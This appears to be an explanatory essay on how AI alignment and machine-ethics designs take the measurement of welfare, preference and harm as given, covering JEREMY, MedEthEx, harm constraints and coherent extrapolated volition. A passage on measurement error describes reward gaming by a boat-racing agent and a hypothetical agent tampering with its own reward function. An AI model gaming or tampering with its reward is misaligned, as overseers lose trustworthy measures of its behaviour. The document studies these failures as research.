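# Alignment Proposals That Take the Measurement of Welfare, Preference or Harm as Given

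## What is the measurement problem, and what does it mean to set it aside?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human wishes, interests or values. Machine ethics, an older and smaller field, tries to build programs that make morally acceptable decisions. In many proposals from both fields, the designer picks something for the system to serve or avoid, such as people's welfare, their preferences, or harm to them, and then works out how the system should act once it has a figure for that quantity. How to get the figure is a separate question, and designers often write little about it.

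The *target quantity* is what an AI system is meant to serve or avoid, such as welfare, preference or harm. The *measurement problem* is how to choose that quantity, build a way to measure it, and know how inaccurate the measurements are. To *bracket* the problem is to assume that a good measurement is available and work on the rest of the design. This is a normal way to do research, since nobody could work on one problem if they had to solve all the others first. But the measurement problem still has to be solved, and how much work that leaves depends on the quantity and on how accurate the measurement has to be.

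### One patient, three quantities

A fictional case from a medical ethics journal shows how welfare, preference and harm can diverge. Mr. Benjamin, a construction worker with heart failure, fractured a vertebra at work. The hospital bans smoking, and staff took his cigarettes when he arrived. Five days later he is short-tempered, refuses nicotine patches, will not hold still for blood draws and threatens to leave. His doctor wonders whether he would do better if the hospital let him smoke.

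The easy part is establishing Mr. Benjamin's preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". He prefers a cigarette to no cigarette and has told the whole medical team so.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Hedonists count the balance of pleasure over pain, so five days of withdrawal weigh against the ban. Desire theorists count how far people get what they want, but Mr. Benjamin presumably wants his back to heal as well as wanting the cigarette, so this settles less than it seems to. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or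 not they want or enjoy them. Health would probably be on the list, which counts against allowing the cigarette, and autonomy might be too, which counts in favour of allowing it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a clearer case in which preference and welfare diverge. In his example, a drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and anyone who skips a dose suffers. An addict satisfies one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to see how this makes the addict's life better.

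*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted definition of harm, which is that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Measuring harm therefore means comparing her actual welfare with her welfare in a course of events that never happened.

In the journal's two commentaries on Mr. Benjamin, the writers disagree about harm. Roizen and Hasan (2008), in *Balancing Health Promotion and Healing, Commentary 1*, argue that smoking speeds up heart disease and slows bone healing, and that a caregiver may never raise such risks unnecessarily. Clive (2008), in *Balancing Health Promotion and Healing, Commentary 2*, replies that smoking does this damage over years, not over a hospital stay, so there is no strong medical argument against it for now. He adds that a patient with the capacity to decide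 is entitled to have the team honour his decisions, though he doubts the hospital can waive its rule.

Whether the cigarette harms him depends as much on the comparison as on the medical facts. It harms him at least a little compared with a quiet week in bed with a nicotine patch, but it may well leave him better off compared with walking out with an unstable spine, as he is threatening to do. Richens and colleagues deal with this by having the analyst name a default action, such as a placebo in a drug trial. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead compare the outcome with a default level of utility. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, sees a deeper problem. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), he argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been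 better off otherwise, nor true that he would not have been.

### Utility, reward, proxies and oracles

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. For a patient who cares only about survival, it could give 1 to recovery and 0 to death. An action's *expected utility* is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. A system can then try to make this sum as large as possible.

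Utility functions became popular partly for reasons of measurement. According to the encyclopedia entry on well-being, pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal. Ease of measurement also influences the choice of target in alignment. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) observe that social scientists have established methods for measuring preferences, while many moral notions are hard to measure, and they warn that a convenient target isn't necessarily the correct one.

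In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. The *reward function* is the software that computes this number from information about the situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states that the user has to define it. The hope is that the reward function, which determines what the machine learns to pursue, will match a person's utility function, which describes what that person prefers.

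The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) spells out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. When goals meet them, the result guarantees that a suitable number exists, but it gives no method for finding that number for Mr. Benjamin.

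A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes a familiar example in which developers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly, scoring many points without finishing the race. The score was a proxy for racing well. Preferences may themselves be proxies. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things, not the proper target.

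An *oracle* is a source, assumed in a proof, that returns the value of the target quantity on request, either correctly or within a stated error. Nobody has built one for welfare. To apply the proof, someone has to build an *instrument*, which is whatever produces the reading in practice, such as a survey, a human rater, a harm classifier, or a reward model trained on people's judgements.

### Three tasks inside one problem

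Measuring welfare, preference or harm involves choosing a quantity, building an instrument to measure it, and knowing the instrument's error. This division follows a political science framework that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt to evaluating AI systems. Their running example is measuring text that demeans social groups.

Choosing the quantity means narrowing a vague idea to an explicit definition with observable signs. Wallach and colleagues pick particular groups, then particular linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease, and add up the occurrences. Building the instrument means deciding who or what does the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how the words affect people, and crowdworkers are cheap. Each choice requires its own guidelines and training. Knowing the error means testing the result.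 A colleague might notice, for example, that the chosen patterns leave out common slurs.

The last task is difficult for anything abstract, because there is no agreed true score to check against. Evidence about the error has to be indirect, and an instrument that works for one purpose and population needs testing again before it is used for another.

One reason to keep the tasks apart is that different people are competent at them. Patients and nurses can argue about whether comfort this week or heart health in ten years should count for more, but they have much less chance to do so once an engineer has hidden the answer in a scoring rule's code.

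### Ways for a reading to be wrong

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability does not usually change that much in a year.

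*Validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Some American health systems used predicted care costs to identify the patients with the greatest care needs. But costs also reflect access to care. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the standards of validity and reliability to language models that grade other models' output.

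*Random error* varies from reading to reading and averages out. Measure someone's height with a ruler many times and the slips of the hand go both ways. *Systematic error* leans the same way each time. Jacobs and Wallach's example is height on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, men more often and by more. The difference is easy to write down:

reading = true value + lean + noise

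Averaging many readings reduces noise that is as often too high as too low, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias. A reading can also be perfectly reliable and still wrong, as when a man enters the same exaggerated height on every site he joins.

*Tampering* occurs when the system being judged changes the reading without a matching change in the target quantity. A hospital program whose score depends on patients' comfort ratings would be tampering if it edited the ratings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent writes its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

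Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, distinguish tampering from "reward gaming", where the agent exploits a flaw in a reward function that is running exactly as written, as in the boat race. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, but tampering calls for protecting the software, the hardware and the human feedback from interference. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "wireheading" for interference with the measuring process, and concludes that agents must not be able to control their own reward signals. Tampering can make an instrument that worked well for years fail as soon as a capable system gets access to it.

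### The form of a conditional design

A design that brackets the measurement problem makes a claim of the form "if the oracle is good enough, the system behaves well". This is a *conditional design*. More exactly, let Q(x) be the true value of the target quantity in situation x, and O(x) the oracle's answer:

If |O(x) − Q(x)| ≤ ε in every situation x that the system meets, then the system behaves well.

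Setting ε to zero assumes a perfect oracle. The largest ε for which the claim still holds is the design's *error tolerance*. This can differ by kind of error, so a design might tolerate a lot of random noise but very little systematic bias.

Such a claim can fall short in two ways. The conditional may be false, so that the system misbehaves even with good measurements. Or it may be true but unusable, because no instrument is accurate to within ε. The difficulty of measuring welfare therefore doesn't refute the conditional, but proving the conditional doesn't show that anyone should deploy the system.

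Careful authors say explicitly that they are taking the measurement as given. Richens and colleagues say they assume knowledge of the environment's causal model, and they take the user's utility function as given. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) leaves open what the reward encodes, and suggests it could be any of the six targets Gabriel distinguishes: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being or values. Other designs use *relocation*, which means handing the measurement problem to another part of the design, such as a user, a recording process or a prior (the system's starting assumptions), where somebody still has to do the measuring.

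Bracketing the measurement problem may favour some targets over others. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical side first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximise a total, but rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the total, may be much harder to guarantee in a system built around optimisation. If he is right, a designer who assumes that the oracle returns a number has already made part of the choice that bracketing was supposed to postpone.

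### Two neighbouring problems

Measurement is a separate problem from *prediction*, which is working out what an action will cause. An example from Richens and colleagues shows the difference. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so survival is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is also 0.8. A system with perfect predictions and survival as its target has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it (0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients). Whether those deaths should count for more is a question about what quantity to target, which better forecasts of survival can't answer.

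With harm, though, measurement is hard to separate from prediction. The 10% figure depends on what would have happened to the same patients without treatment, which we cannot learn from outcome statistics alone. Any measure of harm therefore includes a causal prediction, and errors in that prediction become errors in the measurement.

The other neighbouring problem is *pursuit*, which means getting a system to go after the target it is given. A system trained on flawless readings of welfare could still learn some other rule that happened to agree with welfare on the wards where it trained. Gabriel, and later Dale and Saad, split alignment into a normative part, which is deciding which values a system should have, and a technical part, which is making the system act on them. Choosing the quantity belongs to the normative part and pursuit to the technical one. Building the instrument and knowing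 its error don't clearly belong to either, which may be one reason they get less attention. Some designers do treat measurement as a separate task. The machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, separate gathering information from deciding what to do with it.

### How common bracketing is

The best count comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, removed those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper against a list of questions.

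Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described the term "values". Yet 90% treated values as measurable, which the question sheet defines as recordable in data with negligible loss of precision. This comes close to assuming an oracle for values. Most of the papers (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% worked from principles.

Smart and colleagues publish what a reader needs to judge how reliable these numbers are. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

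| Question | Main finding | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define value? | 79% no | 75% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Are values measurable? | 90% yes | 89% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 86% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| "Thin" or "thick" (socially situated) account of values? | 66% thin | 53% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

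The bottom two rows are too weak to support conclusions. The findings on measurability and preferences look more reliable than their coefficients suggest, because when nearly every answer is the same, chance agreement is high and both statistics come out low. The 79% is less reliable. If it pools all the annotators' answers, both readers said "no" on only about two thirds of the papers, which is still a clear majority. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%. They discussed some disagreements and left others unresolved, which may account for part of the gap.

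The sample is also skewed toward preferences, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from human feedback will mostly be about that method, which relies on preferences. The 82% therefore applies to this branch of alignment research, and a sample that started from machine ethics could look quite different.

Leaving values undefined also differs from openly setting them aside, and the survey doesn't separately count papers that state their assumption. A few clearly do. Smart and colleagues quote Leike and colleagues, who call their approach agnostic about ethics and preferences "provided we can supply enough feedback", which makes the design conditional on that feedback. They also quote a 2022 OpenAI paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which reports aligning the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, and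 not to human values more broadly.

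## How do machine-ethics programs get their numbers for welfare and harm?

A person usually types in the numbers for welfare and harm. Machine-ethics programs tend to be small, and their designers usually describe the inputs exactly, so it is easy to find where the measuring happens.

### Pleasure as arithmetic

The plainest example is JEREMY, presumably named after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic". Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, minus displeasure, counting everyone affected equally. In its full form the calculation is:

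total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The sum includes everyone the action affects. Intensity ranges from 2 to –2, and duration could be measured in days, but JEREMY leaves duration out for simplicity. For each person and each action, the user picks one of five descriptions, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods. The program converts the descriptions into 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and adds up the results. The number for a person's welfare is therefore a user's rough guess, on a scale where the programmers chose to count "very" twice as much as "somewhat".

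In a made-up case using the full formula, action A gives one person a day of pleasure of intensity 2 with probability 0.8, and gives somebody else a day of mild displeasure (–1) with probability 0.5. Action B gives one person a day of pleasure of intensity 1 with probability 0.9.

A: (2 × 1 × 0.8) + (–1 × 1 × 0.5) = 1.1

B: 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The program recommends A. But if the first person's pleasure was really a 1, A scores only 0.3 and B is clearly better. B is also better if the true intensity is anything below 1.75, the probability is below 0.7, or the pleasure lasts less than 21 hours instead of 24. JEREMY's intensity scale moves in whole points, so the smallest possible mistake on it is four times as large as the one that produces a tie here. The two actions do have close scores, and if B had scored 0.1, the user could have been wrong by a full point and still got the right answer.

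Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson defended this way of dividing the work in 2007. They accepted that getting the information is a challenge for AI research, but argued that it "can be separated" from computing the right action once the information is available. They added that a human utilitarian would need the same information. *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) repeats this point. They thought that, with the same data, a machine might do better than a person because it calculates strictly, is impartial and can consider every available action.

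The separability claim is true of the arithmetic, since adding up numbers doesn't require knowing where they came from. Whether a designer can safely work on estimation and decision separately depends on what the decision rule does with errors. The comparison with people is weaker, because people who have little idea how much pleasure an action will cause don't usually do the sum, and instead do things like keep their promises and take the medicine their doctor prescribed.

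The essay *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes HedonMed, an imagined utilitarian medical agent that calculates when it has all the necessary information about a patient's body and mind, and follows ordinary moral rules when it lacks the information or the time. This is more sensible than always calculating, but it only helps when HedonMed can detect that its information is inadequate. If a nurse confidently enters a 2 that should have been a 1, no value is missing, so HedonMed calculates with the wrong number.

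### Duties on a scale from –2 to +2

Anderson and colleagues moved on from utilitarianism, JEREMY's theory, because, they argued, it can permit killing one person to save five, not because the numbers were hard to get. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them, and to a short list of such duties from medical ethics.

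The resulting program, MedEthEx, advises on a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommends. Should the worker try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the refusal? Each option gets a score for avoiding harm, for doing good and for respecting the patient's autonomy. In one training case, a man with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs:

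| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | –1 |
| Accept refusal | –2 | –2 | +2 |
| Difference (accept minus try again) | –4 | –4 | +3 |

The ethicist's answer is to accept the refusal, because a competent adult has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body. The program learned from four such cases, plus the same four with the options swapped, using a technique that searches for logical rules consistent with every example. The rule it found is to try again when the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a large loss of benefit. The designers count only 18 possible cases of the dilemma, and the rule also gives the approved answer in the other 14.

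The rule's recommendations depend heavily on the scores. Suppose the worker suspects that the religious man isn't deciding freely. The autonomy score for accepting his decision drops from +2 to +1, the difference drops from 3 to 2, and MedEthEx recommends trying again. To score autonomy correctly, the worker has to judge whether the patient understands his situation, whether anyone is pressuring him, and whether pain, medication, irrational fear or passing values are distorting his choice.

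Mr. Benjamin, the smoker with the broken vertebra, is a harder case than any of the four. He refuses nicotine patches, which is the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. If the staff think he is deciding freely, the program's output is to accept his refusal. If they think nicotine withdrawal is driving his decision, the output depends on how much harm he will suffer without a patch, and they have to score that too. The staff therefore make most of the ethical judgments before the program runs.

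The designers said that one reason they built an adviser first, rather than an autonomous machine, was that people can supply the data. The user answers questions in the interface, which converts the answers into scores. This is relocation, in the sense introduced earlier, because it leaves the measurement problem to the healthcare worker.

EthEl, a later system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication, needs less help at the moment of decision. A doctor enters in advance the most harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take to reach that level, then does the same for lost benefit. The scores then rise with time. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives the example of an imaginary patient called Edith. When she is an hour late and in no danger, a reminder scores 0 for harm, 0 for benefit and –1 for autonomy, and staying quiet scores 0, 0 and 2, so EthEl stays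 quiet. Several hours later a reminder scores 2, 2 and –1, and EthEl issues one. Once the doctor has filled in the form, the system tracks only the time, so the scores don't change if Edith is more fragile than the doctor expected.

The essay calls setting the initial values "critical and controversial" and says that any attempt to build ethics into machines has to put numbers on values somehow.

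### Harm as a logical condition

An older design, from Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), uses a partial definition of harm with no numbers in it. It starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not injure people or let them come to harm. Weld and Etzioni considered utility functions but thought they would take too much computation, because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan. Their agent can stop at the first plan that reaches its goal without breaking a constraint.

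Their running example is a software agent with orders to free up disk space. The quickest way might be to delete the only copy of somebody's paper. To prevent this the designer writes a "dont-disturb" constraint, C, which holds for a file if the file still exists or has a backup on tape. Let W₀ be the world when the agent receives its order and Wⱼ the world after step j of its plan. For every file and every step:

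if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

The constraint forbids the agent from losing any more files but doesn't require it to rescue files that were already lost. If a step might violate the constraint, the planner searches for a way to prevent that, such as making a backup first, and drops the step if it finds none. Constraints of this kind take priority over the user's orders. A weaker "restore" constraint, for tidying up afterwards, has lower priority than the orders and only has to hold at the end.

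This definition compares the world after an action with the world before it, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Weld and Etzioni can use the simpler comparison because they assume that only the agent changes the world, so without the action the world would have stayed as it was. They also assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state and that its actions have fully predictable effects. These assumptions are nearly true on a computer with little other activity. In a hospital, patients get better and worse by themselves, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the agent some declines it didn't cause and miss some recoveries it prevented.

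Replacing numbers with conditions doesn't remove the need for accuracy, either. A single false record that a backup finished can lead the agent to destroy the only copy of a file while satisfying every constraint it knows about. A yes-or-no condition also can't express degrees of harm. Weld and Etzioni note that reaching a goal can require some harm, and the question is how much. They list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to drop the assumption of complete information and whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm.

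### Estimated casualties and simulated danger

Military targeting requires judging harm by degree. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate module, the governor, that checks an autonomous weapon's proposed lethal actions against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The constraints are expressed in logic, much as in Weld and Etzioni's design. If the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning system, which can then look for another plan, and warns the operator of a possible ethical violation.

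But force also has to be proportionate, and to check this the governor needs an estimate of collateral damage, the harm an attack does to people and things other than its target. Much of the measurement problem lies in making that estimate, because someone has to decide which people in the area count as civilians, what to assume about a building the sensors can't see into, and how a damaged clinic compares with a damaged bridge. More recent guardrails for AI agents use an estimated probability of harm in much the same way.

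The roboticist Alan Winfield's group instead had a robot work out the consequences itself. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment in which one small robot shares a space with a second robot, which stands in for a human and is heading for a hole. The first robot carries a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what each available action would lead to for both of them. Every simulated outcome gets a danger score, and an ethical rule puts the stand-in human's safety ahead of the first robot's own. As a result, the first robot sometimes puts itself at risk to block the second robot's path.

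In an interview with the electronics magazine Elektor, Winfield says the method works "providing the robot can sense the world sufficiently well" and can copy what it senses accurately into its internal model. That requirement doesn't cover welfare because welfare is trivial in this set-up, where falling into the hole is bad and nothing else matters much. Nearly all the difficulty is in prediction and timing. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) shows that when two stand-in humans are in danger at once, the robot sometimes dithers and saves neither. He adds that he doesn't claim the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept.

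Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* argues that it is practical to start with consequences because a simulator can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. That seems right for consequences such as positions and collisions. The simulator can estimate that a robot will end up in a hole, but the designers wrote the score for how bad that is.

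### How typical these designs are

The field is small. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They excluded purely theoretical work and papers where ethics wasn't the main focus. Few of these machines have been tested in the physical world. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own, and describe most other work, including Arkin's, as theory or simulation. In a simulation, the programmer decides where the civilians are, so the machine's reading of their positions can be correct by design.

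*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that groups a representative selection of works by the source that guides their ethical decisions. Twenty are based on rules or duties and eight on consequences, with two works in both groups. Designs like JEREMY that add up welfare are therefore a minority. But rule-based designs, which include MedEthEx and Arkin's work, often need a measure of harm too.

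Zhong and colleagues divide the field by the source of a system's guidance, how the system decides and how researchers evaluate it. Their evaluation headings cover computational efficiency, ethical performance against a normative standard or people's judgments, and empirical and formal methods, but none covers whether the inputs were right. A test on real patients could still catch bad inputs, but many tests can't. For example, the 14 remaining cases for MedEthEx came as ready-made scores, so they tested the rule on the assumption that someone had scored the patient correctly.

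### Fixed and flexible meanings

The separability claim also assumes that everyone knows what information to collect. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Arvan argues that they don't, and that programmers have three bad options. They can fix the meaning of a word like "happiness", but utilitarians disagree about what it means, much as philosophers disagree about well-being, and any strict definition will sometimes give answers that most people reject. They can let the machine choose between meanings, but it may then settle on one that excuses something appalling, as the supercomputer in the film *I, Robot* does when it enslaves humanity to keep it safe. Or they can have the machine learn meanings from human behaviour, which includes theft and murder. Arvan proposes that machines instead simulate possible pasts and futures and keep renegotiating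 meanings with people, as he thinks humans do.

Arvan is right that "pleasure" has to mean something before anyone can collect figures for it. But film plots are not strong evidence, and disagreement over hard cases doesn't show that no definition is good enough for a narrow job. JEREMY and MedEthEx leave their terms vague and let the human user interpret them, an approach that his three options don't quite cover. A machine can't then exploit the vagueness, but two users can mean different things by "severe harm" and never find out.

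The best defence is that in a limited domain people will mean roughly the same thing. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because healthcare workers probably have the information to judge how far a duty is at stake, and because medical ethicists agree with each other more than specialists in other areas of applied ethics do. The Andersons added in 2007 that medicine has a goal almost everyone accepts, the patient's best possible health. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* points out that patients already put numbers on their feelings. When asked to rate their pain from 1 to 10, they complain but give a figure, or a range such as "between 4 and 6".

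That range covers a bit over a fifth of the pain scale. The same share of JEREMY's scale is almost 0.9 of a point, more than three times the change needed to produce a tie between actions A and B. This wouldn't matter for a patient in agony who could have morphine.

People disagree about harm in medicine too. The commentators on Mr. Benjamin disagreed about whether smoking would harm him. Even when ethicists agree on what to do about a patient with given scores, nurses may disagree about what those scores should be. A hospital could easily check this by having two nurses separately answer MedEthEx's questions about the same fifty patients and counting how often the program gave them the same advice. Anderson and colleagues don't report such a test.

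## Can idealised wishes define the target, and on whose scale?

A designer can define the target by a procedure instead of having people type in scores for welfare or harm. The target is then roughly "whatever people would want if they were better informed and had thought it over", and the AI system has to work out what that is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains, the designer refers to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, without spelling the values out. Bostrom favours this mainly because a superintelligent system would probably reason better than its designers, so they should leave as much of the thinking to it as they can. But they still have to choose the question, and asking what humanity would want on reflection could give a very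 different answer from asking what is morally right, another option Bostrom considers.

### What the procedures would have to compute

The best-known proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His *volition* is box B, because he would ask for that if he knew where the diamond was. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies the idea to everyone alive:

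1. Model each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
2. Work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further together with everyone else.
3. Rate each result for *spread* (how unpredictable it is), *muddle* (how far it contradicts itself) and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain to the person today).
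4. Act where the extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
5. Let the result rewrite or replace the procedure.

Yudkowsky had doubts about step 4 before he published, because a rule that requires broad agreement could make a bad first version too hard to replace. But most of the difficulty is in step 2, which he describes as "something complicated". He thinks nobody could write it as an ordinary program, and that designers would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI.

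Step 2 also leaves a lot to the designer. Mr. Benjamin is in withdrawal, so he might still want a cigarette even if he knew everything about bone healing. If he were more like the person he wishes he were, he might not smoke at all. The answer depends on whether his craving counts as part of him or as something the procedure should remove.

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give a mathematical definition. The definition uses detailed recordings of one person's brain to pick out a model of how that person would respond to any input. It then places the modelled person in a simulated setting with a great deal of time and computing power. The person eventually writes down a utility function, which the AI aims to maximise. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can reason about its probable output, much as a mathematician can reason about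 digits of pi that nobody has calculated. The designer chooses the person, the recordings and the setting. Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

*Indirect decision theory*, a short post on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The AI should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Even with utility defined this way, "expected utility if the AI does this" still needs a definition, and decision theorists disagree about it. The post proposes to delegate that question to the AI too.

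Caspar Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, leaves out the deliberation. He works with cellular automata, which are toy universes made of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a universe has a label saying that it is a person or what it wants. So for every pattern of cells *s* and every conceivable utility function *u*, he asks how probable it is that somebody who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen to put *s* there. Bayes' theorem turns this into the probability that *u* is the pattern's goal:

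P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Suppose a pattern has only two possible goals: survival (prior probability 0.2) and indifference to everything (0.8). Somebody who wanted survival would choose this pattern 8% of the time, and somebody indifferent would choose it 1% of the time. The probability that its goal is survival is then 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.008) = 2/3. If survival is worth 1 and the pattern survives, its welfare is 2/3.

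In the full version, the welfare of a pattern *s* is the sum of u(h) × P(u | s) over all possible utility functions, where *h* is the whole history of the universe. The system then adds up the welfare of every pattern at every moment. Meaningless patterns should mostly count as indifferent and drop out of the total. The sum can be infinite or change with the order of addition, and Oesterheld says the formula isn't immediately applicable. The designer also has to supply a definition of rational choice and the prior probabilities, which Oesterheld calls "ultimately subjective", so much of the measurement problem moves to the prior.

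### Does a hypothetical answer settle anything?

All these proposals depend on being able to specify a procedure without knowing its result. Scientists often do this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it experimentally. Christiano and Oesterheld wrote down definitions, so the premise is true in a narrow sense. It is less clear whether anyone can specify the *right* procedure. Arbital acknowledges that terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" themselves seem complicated and value-laden.

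Yudkowsky replies that the programmers don't have to get the procedure exactly right, since a satisfactory first version can find a better one. He accepts that different starting points may lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as all of them would be good to live under. This works if the first version is close enough, but one that is badly wrong about what people want will probably also be wrong about how they want it corrected.

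There is no good way to check an extrapolated wish for errors. A nurse who doubts a pain score can ask the patient, but an extrapolated wish can only be checked with the present person, whose possible mistakes were the reason for extrapolating. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build such a system, look at its output and reject it because the future contains too few glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a bug that turns their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he notes that somebody from 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, so a judge's horror is weak evidence of an error.

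Another premise is that idealised wishes would largely agree. Nobody has direct evidence on this, because nobody's wishes have been idealised. Arbital expects partial agreement. Nearly everybody would object to an AI killing them to make paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. It adds that if even the wish not to die failed to cohere, the designers would probably have picked a silly way to extrapolate. Blaming the method is reasonable for one strange result, but if designers do so for every disagreement, no result can count against convergence. Arbital also warns that a team that tried a dozen definitions would probably stop at the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

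Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after reflection, would happily live in a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. It suggests a yes-or-no check on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result fails, the system tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. If the new result also fails, the system shuts down. This is probably a sensible precaution, but it gives the people who build the AI a veto over everybody else, which is much of what the proposal was trying to avoid.

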